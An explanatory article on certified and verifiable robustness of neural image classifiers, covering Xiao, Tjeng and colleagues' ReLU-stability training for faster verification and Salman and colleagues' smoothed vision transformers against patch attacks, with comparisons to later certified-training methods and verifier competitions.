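# Aleksander Mądry's work on certifiable and verifiable robustness of neural networks

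## What does it mean to prove that a neural network is robust?

Aleksander Mądry is a computer scientist best known for his work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on adversarial training, which makes neural networks more resistant to deliberately manipulated inputs. He later became head of preparedness at OpenAI, which moved him to a role on AI reasoning in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported. He resigned in May 2026 and, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), was returning in October to work alongside Jakub Pachocki, a scientist at the company. He is also the last-named author of two papers, presented at conferences in 2019 and 2022, that seek mathematical proofs of robustness, whereas adversarial training relies on experiments. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) describes how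 to train networks so that a computer can prove their robustness faster. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) presents image classifiers with a guarantee against attackers who can change a small patch of an image in any way.

Both papers concern networks that classify images. Such a network passes pixel values through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to produce one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that the network misclassifies it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see, and the network may still be wrong with high confidence.

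Robustness is only meaningful if the attacker's changes are limited, because an attacker who may change anything can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give a less obvious example in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each of them by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell them apart. A claim of robustness therefore always needs a threat model, which specifies exactly what changes the attacker may make.

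### Two threat models

Xiao and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel at once, but each by at most a small amount ε. An altered version x′ of a picture x is allowed if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The set of all such pictures is the ℓ∞ ball around x. They used ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ε = 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 values correspond to two and eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

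Salman and colleagues study patch attacks instead. The attacker picks one small contiguous region, in practice a square, and can put anything inside it, but can't change the rest of the picture. This threat model is meant to cover physical attacks such as stickers, printed glasses or patterned clothing. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a square of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of the picture.

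Neither set of alterations contains the other. Turning a black square white is far outside a ball of radius 8/255, and a faint change spread over the whole picture does not fit inside a small patch. A proof of robustness under one threat model therefore does not guarantee robustness under the other. The exact radius also matters within the ℓ∞ family. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy under attack dropped sharply when ε was slightly larger.

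### Attack and training as one problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of robust training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, and S for the set of allowed changes δ. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. E is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the population of interest. In the innermost part of the formula, an attacker chooses the most damaging allowed change to each picture. The resulting losses are then averaged, and the outermost part selects the weights that make this average as small as possible. Formulations of this kind are much older than deep learning, and Mądry and colleagues trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald.

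If the formula's inner maximum is close to zero for a picture, no allowed change produces a large loss, so the network is guaranteed not to be fooled by any allowed change. This guarantee is hard to obtain because nobody has a quick way to compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an approximation. It starts from a random point in the allowed set and repeats one step:

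x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether a small increase in its value would raise or lower the loss. PGD moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed set, the projection Π brings the picture back into it. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

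Adversarial training deals with the outer minimum. For each batch of training pictures, it runs PGD against the current network, replaces the pictures with the altered versions, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result, this adjustment lowers the inner maximum if the functions are smooth and the attack has found that maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly here, since the networks have kinks and PGD only gets near a maximum. They rely instead on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

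On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised their wider network's accuracy under a PGD attack with changes of up to 8 brightness levels from 3.5% to 45.8%, while its accuracy on unaltered test pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Adversarial training is an empirical defence because the evidence for it is that known attacks fail more often.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust on a particular picture, because anyone can check the altered picture, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust. If the loss were a concave function of the alteration, like a hill with one summit, climbing from any starting point would lead to the top. If the loss there were too low to flip the prediction, that would prove the network robust on that picture. But a neural network's loss has many separate summits. PGD climbs whichever one it starts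 on, and there may be a higher one elsewhere in the allowed set.

Mądry and colleagues looked for points with higher loss by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The local maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. They also wrote that the experiment does not rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

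Their own tables show how much measured accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. The same MNIST network correctly classified 93.2% of test images under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points. A weak attack can make a network seem far more robust than it is. A CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples had 95.1% accuracy against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD.

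PGD itself has failed in this way. When Mądry and colleagues limited the overall (Euclidean, or ℓ2) size of the change instead of the change per pixel, PGD could not fool their MNIST network even with changes big enough to turn one digit into another. That result was not believable, and an attack that doesn't use gradients showed that the network was much more fragile. They think this probably happened because the first layer had learned to threshold pixels to black or white, which leaves almost no slope for PGD to follow. Similarly, Salman and colleagues cite several patch defences that looked sound until other researchers designed stronger attacks against them.

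### Three accuracies and their order

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. This is the quantity researchers want to know, but they usually can't measure it directly. PGD accuracy, the share still classified correctly after a PGD attack, is an upper bound on it. Provable accuracy, the share classified correctly with a proof of robustness, is a lower bound.

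A made-up test set of 100 pictures shows why. Suppose that they fall into five groups:

| Group | Pictures | PGD accuracy | True robust accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any alteration | 5 | no | no | no |
| PGD finds a damaging alteration | 15 | no | no | no |
| A damaging alteration exists, PGD misses it | 7 | counts | no | no |
| Robust, but no proof | 11 | counts | counts | no |
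| Robust, with proof | 62 | counts | counts | counts |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** | **73** | **62** |

A picture with a valid proof is robust by definition, so the 62 must be among the 73. A picture that stays correct under every allowed alteration also stays correct under the particular one that PGD tries, so the 73 must be among the 80. Hence

provable accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ PGD accuracy

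for the same network, pictures and threat model. An experimenter who has only the attack and the proof method sees 80 and 62, and 18 pictures of unknown status in between. A better attack can only bring the 80 down, and a better proof method can only push the 62 up.

The gap in real experiments can be narrow or very wide. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Xiao and colleagues measured a PGD accuracy of 92.05% and a provable accuracy of 80.68%. Their proof method also found enough adversarial examples to show that the true robust accuracy was at most 81.70%, so it was known to within about one percentage point. PGD had overstated it by more than ten points, because it missed a damaging alteration on at least 1,035 of the 10,000 test pictures. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one of their networks had a PGD accuracy of 31.28% and a provable accuracy of 7.09%. There the proof method mostly ran out of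 time, and the true figure could be almost anywhere between the two.

### Three routes to a proof

For a picture x with correct class y, the margin is the score of class y minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at x if this margin stays positive for every allowed x′. A proof therefore has to show that the smallest margin is at least some value above zero. An attack can't show this, because it computes the margin only at particular points and so gives only an upper bound on the smallest margin. There are three main ways to prove the lower bound.

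Exact verification splits the problem into cases. Most of the networks in question consist of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and finding the smallest margin is easy. But a ReLU that is on for some allowed alterations and off for others splits the problem in two, so n such units can give up to 2ⁿ cases. Xiao and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver to search these cases, and train the network so that fewer units switch. Given enough time, the search ends in either a proof or an adversarial example for any network, however it was trained. But Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a single input could take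 many hours, so they stopped each search after 120 seconds. Their provable accuracies therefore depend on the time limit as well as on the network.

Relaxation replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set holds no wrong answer, the input is robust. A small example from Xiao and colleagues shows how this method can miss a robust input. Take an input z between 0 and 1, two hidden units with values z + 2 and −z + 2, and an output that adds them. The output is always 4, because z cancels. Interval arithmetic, a simple form of relaxation, tracks only the range of each unit. One unit lies between 2 and 3 and the other between 1 and 2, so it puts the sum between 3 and 5. If the prediction changed whenever the output fell below 3.5, the method would fail to give a proof, although the output never changes. Relaxations are fast, but they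 leave many robust inputs without a certificate, and more time does not help. They also tend to need networks trained for that same relaxation. Xiao and colleagues report that when Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues tried their method on a network built for a rival relaxation, they could prove less than 10% of inputs robust.

Smoothing makes many altered copies of the input, has an ordinary classifier label each one, and takes the most common label as the prediction. If each copy shows only a small part of the picture, as in the work of Salman and colleagues, a patch of limited size can affect only a limited number of copies. When the leading class is too far ahead for those copies to change the winner, no patch of that size can change the prediction. The proof involves counting votes rather than analyzing the inside of the network, so the network's size does not make it harder. But the proof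 covers only the vote, and the underlying classifier on its own may be as fragile as before. The classifier also has to run on every copy, and a close vote yields no certificate even if no patch could change the result.

The two papers use different terms. Xiao and colleagues use "verification" for exact methods and "certification" for relaxations, but note that researchers who work on relaxations use both words for their own methods. Salman and colleagues call any defence with a guarantee "certified". Their "certified accuracy" is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee. This is a provable accuracy in the sense above, and it is a lower bound for the same reason.

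## How can a network be trained so that its robustness is easier to prove?

Xiao and colleagues consider verification while designing the training process, an approach they call co-design, whereas researchers usually consider it only after training. They use adversarial training to make the network robust, and add penalties and pruning steps to make it faster to verify. An exact verifier still supplies the proof, so these additions cannot make the proof less valid, but they can affect how long verification takes and how accurate and robust the network is.

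### Where the time goes

They use a verifier by Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake, which turns the question about each picture into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every ReLU, the verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the unit's input that hold for all allowed alterations of the picture. If l is at least 0, the verifier replaces the ReLU with a copy of its input. If u is at most 0, it replaces the ReLU with zero. In both cases the ReLU is stable. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier adds a variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

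Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, sets out the standard encoding of an unstable ReLU with input z and output y:

y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  y ≤ u·a

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. To avoid trying every combination, the solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. The result is a linear program that is easy to solve but allows outputs the real network could never produce. With l = −2 and u = 3, for example, an input of z = 0 should give an output of 0, but a = 0.4 allows y to rise to 1.2. If this looser problem contains no wrong answer, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks one unstable ReLU, solves the problem once with a = 0 and once with a = 1, and keeps splitting any case that is still unresolved.

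Each ReLU that training stabilises halves the worst-case work of verification, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains. Stable ReLUs add almost no work, so Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 100 unstable ReLUs out of 1,000 to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

### Five steps on one small network

Most of their experiments use a network with two convolutional layers, of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units. The table shows the results on MNIST at ε = 0.1 as they added one technique after another. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly. The last two columns are averages per picture.

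| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Provable accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,517.9 | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505.3 | 21.99 s |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 502.7 | 11.71 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278.2 | 6.43 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101.0 | 0.49 s |

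For the network trained with adversarial training alone, the verifier had a time limit of one hour per image and ran on only the first 100 images. For the other networks, the limit was 120 seconds per image, and the verifier ran on all 10,000.

ℓ1 regularisation adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, which drives many weights towards zero. Small-weight pruning then sets every weight smaller than 0.001 to exactly zero. Both make the network sparser, and a sparser network gives the solver fewer variables. Adversarial training already pushes in this direction. In a purely linear network, changing every pixel by at most ε can shift an output by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights, so training against the worst change amounts to penalising that sum. But it was clearly not enough here.

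ReLU pruning removes ReLUs that rarely switch between on and off. Xiao and colleagues replace a ReLU with zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with its input if it is off for fewer than 10%.

ℓ1 regularisation, a standard technique, produced by far the largest gain. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to sparsity, but ℓ1 regularisation also removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs, so one cannot tell from their table how much each effect contributed. Pruning small weights provides clearer evidence that sparsity helps, because it nearly halved the solving time while leaving the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged.

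### The stability loss

The last step is the paper's own invention. A ReLU is stable when u and l have the same sign, so sign(u)·sign(l) equals 1 for a stable unit and −1 for an unstable one. Training can't use this expression directly, because it is flat everywhere except where it jumps, and a flat function has no gradient to follow. Xiao and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve and reverse the sign, since training minimises its loss:

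F(u, l) = −tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For a ReLU with bounds (−2, 3), the product u·l is −6, so F = −tanh(−5) ≈ 0.9999, almost the highest possible penalty. For bounds (0.3, 0.8), the product is 0.24 and F = −tanh(1.24) ≈ −0.85, which lowers the total loss. The training loss includes the sum of F over all ReLUs, multiplied by a small weight (0.00012 in the table above).

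The curve is nearly flat at −5, with a slope of about 0.0002, compared with 1 at its steepest. A badly unstable ReLU therefore receives nearly the full penalty but almost no gradient to make it more stable. A ReLU with bounds (−0.2, 0.3) scores about −0.74, not far from the stable one, although the verifier must still check both of its cases. Tsay similarly criticises the loss for ignoring how far a ReLU is from being stable, and proposes penalising the smaller of −l and u for each unstable unit. This penalty is 2 for the bounds (−2, 3), 0.2 for (−0.2, 0.3) and 0 for any stable ReLU.

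Even so, the original loss removed 177 of the 278 unstable ReLUs in the MNIST example and made solving 13 times faster. If removing each one had halved the work, solving would have been 2^177 times faster, so the solver was evidently far from its worst case to begin with. A larger weight on the loss sped up verification further but reduced accuracy more. At a weight of 0.0005, the network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without the loss, and verification was 65 times faster, but ordinary accuracy was one percentage point lower.

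### Getting the bounds during training

The loss needs l and u for every ReLU at every training step. The verifier finds its own bounds by solving linear programs, which is much slower than the matrix multiplications that training normally involves. Xiao and colleagues therefore use interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound from one layer to the next:

u(new) = u·W⁺ + l·W⁻ + b
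l(new) = l·W⁺ + u·W⁻ + b

W⁺ holds the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and b the constants that the layer adds. The upper bound uses the largest possible value of each input that has a positive weight and the smallest possible value of each input that has a negative weight. The inputs may not be able to take these values at the same time, which is why the earlier example with units z + 2 and −z + 2 gave bounds of 3 and 5 for a sum that is always 4.

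Their improved version corrects this particular error. The lower bounds of the two units are 2 and 1, so both ReLUs are always on and pass their inputs through unchanged. The method can therefore skip them and multiply the weights of the two layers together. The weight on z becomes 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, the constants add up to 4, and both bounds are 4.

In the MNIST control network at ε = 0.1, which was trained with every technique except the stability loss, the verifier found an average of 31.7 unstable ReLUs in the third layer. Improved interval arithmetic counted 43.4, and the plain version counted 70.0. Both methods catch every unstable ReLU, but they also penalise some stable ones. The improved version uses more memory and training time, so on CIFAR-10 the researchers had to cut the number of images per training step from 128 to 16.

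They write that the technique can add very little training time. This is true of the version that uses plain interval arithmetic, but that version's provable accuracy was below the control's in three of the five settings. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, for instance, it was 76.70%, against 77.99% for the control.

### Speed, accuracy and size

With improved interval arithmetic, the stability loss raised provable accuracy and cut solving time in all five settings. Each cell lists the control first and the network trained with the stability loss second.

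| Setting | Ordinary accuracy | Provable accuracy | Solving time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 13× |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 8.3× |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 4.2× |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 1.6× |
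| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 3.7× |

These times were measured with the solving spread over 8 processor cores, and they exclude the time the verifier takes to compute its bounds and set up each problem. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, setup took 66 seconds for the control and 53 for the other network, far longer than the solving. Including setup reduces the speed-up to between 2.4 and 3 times on MNIST and between 1.3 and 2.6 times on CIFAR-10. However, searches that ran out of time count as 120 seconds, which makes the slower control networks look faster than they are.

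The stability loss lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points and nearly tripled provable accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network did not necessarily become more robust, because the verifier found adversarial examples showing that its true robust accuracy was at most 22.74%, while the control's is largely unknown and could be higher. The loss had reduced the average number of unstable ReLUs from 666 to 54, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more of them.

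They also trained larger networks, with four convolutional layers and two layers of 512 units, and verified them on the first 1,000 test pictures. Because of memory limits, they went back to plain interval arithmetic. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the larger network had a higher provable accuracy than the small one, at 95.60%. In the other four settings its provable accuracy was lower, and at ε = 0.3 it fell to 59.60%. The verifier ran out of time on about 24% of the pictures at ε = 0.3, so the fall is little evidence of how robust the network was. Setting up each problem now took between 157 and 402 seconds on average.

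### How well the claims hold up

In their introduction, Xiao and colleagues claim the best provable accuracy to date on MNIST at both ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3. For ε = 0.3, their own comparison table contradicts this, listing 82.00% for a relaxation-based method by Matthew Mirman and colleagues and 80.68% for Xiao and colleagues' method. Mirman's team tested only 500 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the two results are too close to rank. For ε = 0.2, the claim is based on a single comparison. The rival papers had not published a figure, so Xiao and colleagues ran the code of Eric Wong and colleagues and obtained 80.29%, compared with 89.79% for their own method.

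Relaxation-based methods did better elsewhere. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mirman's team reported 96.60%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Wong's team reached 53.89%, about eight points above the 45.93% of Xiao and colleagues. At 8/255, Xiao and colleagues reached 20.27%, while the best rival figure was the 35.20% reported by Mirman's team, who used a slightly smaller ε of 7.65/255. Xiao and colleagues describe their method as "slightly less effective" on CIFAR-10, which understates the gap.

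They also call the method universal, meaning that it can be added to any training procedure and should speed up any exact verifier, but they tested it with only one training procedure and one verifier. The argument for the wider claim is still good, because any verifier that splits ReLUs into cases benefits from having fewer to split. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen later built Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The rewritten networks are harder to verify, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes their use as a test in the annual verification competition. This evidence doesn't test the stability loss itself, but it isolates the effect of instability better than the 2018 experiments could, since training with the loss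 also changes the function.

Other researchers have used the idea for different purposes. Tsay restates the loss for networks that replace a complicated function inside a larger optimisation problem, and reports that the new penalties proposed for this use cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with using no penalty. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses another tanh-shaped loss to stabilise ReLUs. Stable units can also help compress a network. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) traces this use to work by Thiago Serra and colleagues in 2020. Xiao and colleagues had suspected such a link. They thought their penalties reduced accuracy on MNIST so little because most networks have far more parameters than they need.

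### Training on the bounds themselves

A more influential approach, interval bound propagation (IBP), appeared within months. Sven Gowal and colleagues also used interval arithmetic during training, but they carried the intervals all the way to the network's output. IBP computes the loss from the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class. If the loss is low enough, the intervals alone prove the training picture robust. IBP is a form of certified training, which can also reduce ReLU instability and so help verifiers that work by splitting cases, according to *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026).

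Training with IBP was hard at first. Gowal and colleagues had to raise ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Surprisingly, training on these loose intervals gives better results than training on tighter relaxations. Tighter relaxations may make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise, an explanation that *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) attributes to Jovanović and colleagues.

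The strongest recent methods for ReLU networks mix the interval loss with a loss on adversarial examples. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two. Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with a term that trains the network to match its answers on attacked pictures to those an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives on clean ones. The table compares provable accuracies at the same ε. The IBP column comes from a later, carefully tuned benchmark by Mao and colleagues.

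| Setting | Xiao and colleagues | IBP, retuned | Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.33% | 98.26% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.68% | 93.80% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.93% | 55.99% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.27% | 35.28% | 35.84% |

The columns differ in more than training, because the newer work also uses larger networks and better verifiers. Ordinary accuracy improved too. The CIFAR-10 networks of Melis and colleagues reach 79.21% and 53.69%, compared with 61.12% and 40.45% for the networks trained with the stability loss.

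At 8/255 there has been almost no progress since IBP. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods under equal conditions and also found that, at the larger ε, the oldest methods still offer some of the best trade-offs between ordinary and provable accuracy. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest figure at this setting is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a specialised design that does not use ReLUs. Kaulen and colleagues also warn that researchers in this field, including those behind Mao's benchmark, commonly choose their training settings using the same test pictures they report results for. When Kaulen's team chose settings using separate pictures, the results were always worse.

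### Verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have improved much too. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits a problem into cases only when those bounds don't settle it. It still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. It won the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and won again in July 2026, when it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

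Verifiers can have bugs that make their answers wrong. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. In 2026 they recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. In the longer term they want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Faster verifiers have not removed the need for co-design. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on their teacher networks, which were trained only adversarially. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it could not prove any of the first ten images robust in any setting, even on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

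α,β-CROWN can run out of time even on networks trained to be easier to verify. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen supplied CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP. At ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved a seven-layer network robust on 66.04% of the test pictures and ran out of time on 6.58%, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. A wider version had higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37% instead of 83.54%, but its provable accuracy was 60.28%, with 14.33% of the pictures unresolved. As with the larger networks of 2018, some of the drop may be due to the time limit rather than the network.

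In the study by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, verifying the MTL-IBP networks at this ε took 208 hours with a time limit of 100 seconds and 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds, but the set of best trade-offs was the same. They argue that researchers should train networks that are quick to verify instead of giving the verifier ever more time to prove robustness on a few more images.

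## How can an image classifier be guaranteed against an adversarial patch?

The first certified defence against patches also used interval bounds. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues published it in 2020 and wrote that it was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Salman and colleagues instead use derandomized smoothing, from Levine and Feizi's *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). They keep its guarantee unchanged and replace the network inside it with a vision transformer (ViT).

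### A vote among columns

A column ablation is a copy of the image that shows one vertical strip, b pixels wide, and masks everything else. The strip can start at any pixel column and wraps around from the right edge to the left, so an image w pixels wide has w such copies. An ordinary network, called the base classifier, labels each copy before the vote.

The guarantee depends on how many strips a patch can overlap. If the patch is m pixels wide and starts at pixel q, a strip overlaps it when the strip starts anywhere from q − b + 1 to q + m − 1. The number of these positions is

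Δ = m + b − 1

At worst, the attacker moves all Δ votes that the patch can affect from the leading class to the runner-up. Each moved vote reduces the lead by two, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Δ. If the lead is greater than 2Δ, no patch of that size can change the prediction.

For ImageNet, Salman and colleagues use images 224 pixels wide and strips of 19 pixels. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, gives Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50, so the leading class must be ahead by more than 100 votes. If only two classes receive votes, a result of 163 to 61 is certified, because the attacker can only reduce it to 113 to 111. A result of 162 to 62 is not, because the attacker can force a tie at 112. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so their version certifies 162 to 62 if the leader has the lower number. The leader doesn't need a majority if the votes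 are scattered, since 110 votes are enough when no other class has more than 9.

The formula depends only on the patch's width, so the same certificate covers a strip 32 pixels wide that runs the full height of the picture and takes up 14% of its area. It doesn't cover a patch 64 pixels wide and 16 high, although that patch has the same area as the 32-pixel square.

Levine and Feizi had earlier defended against scattered pixel changes by showing the classifier a few random pixels at a time. Keeping the visible pixels together works better against patches. In an 8-by-8 image, four random pixels overlap a 3-by-3 patch 46% of the time, while a 2-by-2 block overlaps it 25% of the time. There are also about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to pick 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, too many to check, so the earlier method had to sample them and its guarantee held only with high probability. With 224 columns,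 the defender can run the classifier on every one, which makes the guarantee certain and explains the term "derandomized".

The bound is still pessimistic because it assumes that every overlapping strip had voted for the leading class and that the attacker controls all of those votes. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that several other defences certify more pictures by ruling out combinations that no single patch could produce.

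### Why a transformer?

Most earlier work used convolutional networks such as ResNets, which slide small filters over the picture. These networks combine information from distant parts of the picture only after several layers, and they have to process masked pixels too. A ViT cuts the picture into squares, turns each square into a token (a list of numbers), and combines information from all tokens at every layer. It can also leave out the tokens for fully masked squares. Salman and colleagues therefore expected ViTs to handle ablations better.

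They tested this by changing the base classifier and keeping the smoothing the same. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them for 30 more passes on column ablations. On single ablations, ViT-S, with 22 million weights, was up to 12 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50, with 26 million. The table shows the networks' results for the full vote, against patches covering 2% of the picture. ViT-B is a larger transformer with 86 million weights. The times are for classifying 1,024 pictures.

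| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 76.1% | none | 0.67 s |
| Plain ViT-B | 81.8% | none | 0.95 s |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 3.05 s |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, b = 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| Smoothed ViT-S, b = 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| Smoothed ViT-B, b = 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| Smoothed ViT-B, b = 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 s |
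| Smoothed ViT-B, b = 19, every 10th column | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |
| Smoothed ViT-B, b = 37, every 10th column | 72.6% | 36.1% | 5.9 s |

PatchGuard, by Chong Xiang and colleagues, had the best previous certified accuracy. It relies on a mask of fixed size and on networks whose internal features each depend on a small area of the picture. Its certified accuracy is zero against patches even slightly larger than the mask. The smoothed ViT-B has no such cut-off, and with b = 19 its certified accuracy is 43.8% for patches covering 1% of the picture and 34.3% for patches covering 3%.

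Widening the strips from 19 to 37 pixels at test time raised ViT-B's ordinary accuracy by four points and left its certified accuracy almost unchanged. A wider strip shows more of the object, so more votes are right. But it also raises Δ from 50 to 68, which raises the required lead from more than 100 votes to more than 136. These effects nearly cancel on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 pixels wide, certified accuracy drops steeply once the strips are wider than about 4 pixels.

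### How much of the gain comes from the transformer

The comparison at b = 19 overstates the ViT's advantage. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues also varied the strip width during training, and ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27% at b = 37. ViT-S gained only 1.3 points from wider strips. The gap shrank from 13 points to 6, so about half of the ViT's original advantage came from a strip width that suited the ResNet badly.

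Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) found the opposite ranking among larger networks in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*. When they compared networks of nearly equal size at b = 19, a convolutional ResNeXt-101 reached 34.97% certified accuracy and a plain ViT-B reached 28.71%, although their small ViT did beat ResNet-50. Differences in pretraining may explain part of the disagreement, since Salman and colleagues started from DeiT, a ViT trained with a different recipe. In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie found that DeiT beat the original ViT by 3 to 11 points on a related patch task, although the two were equally accurate on unaltered pictures. They add that it is still unclear why transformers do better here.

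One possible reason is the way convolutional networks react to masked pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues studied this in a companion paper, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), with Mądry as last author. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares and recorded how the predictions changed. A ResNet-50 classified a partly masked photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. With half of each picture masked, its predictions across ImageNet were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze and carton. A ViT-S that dropped the missing tokens did not show this bias, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

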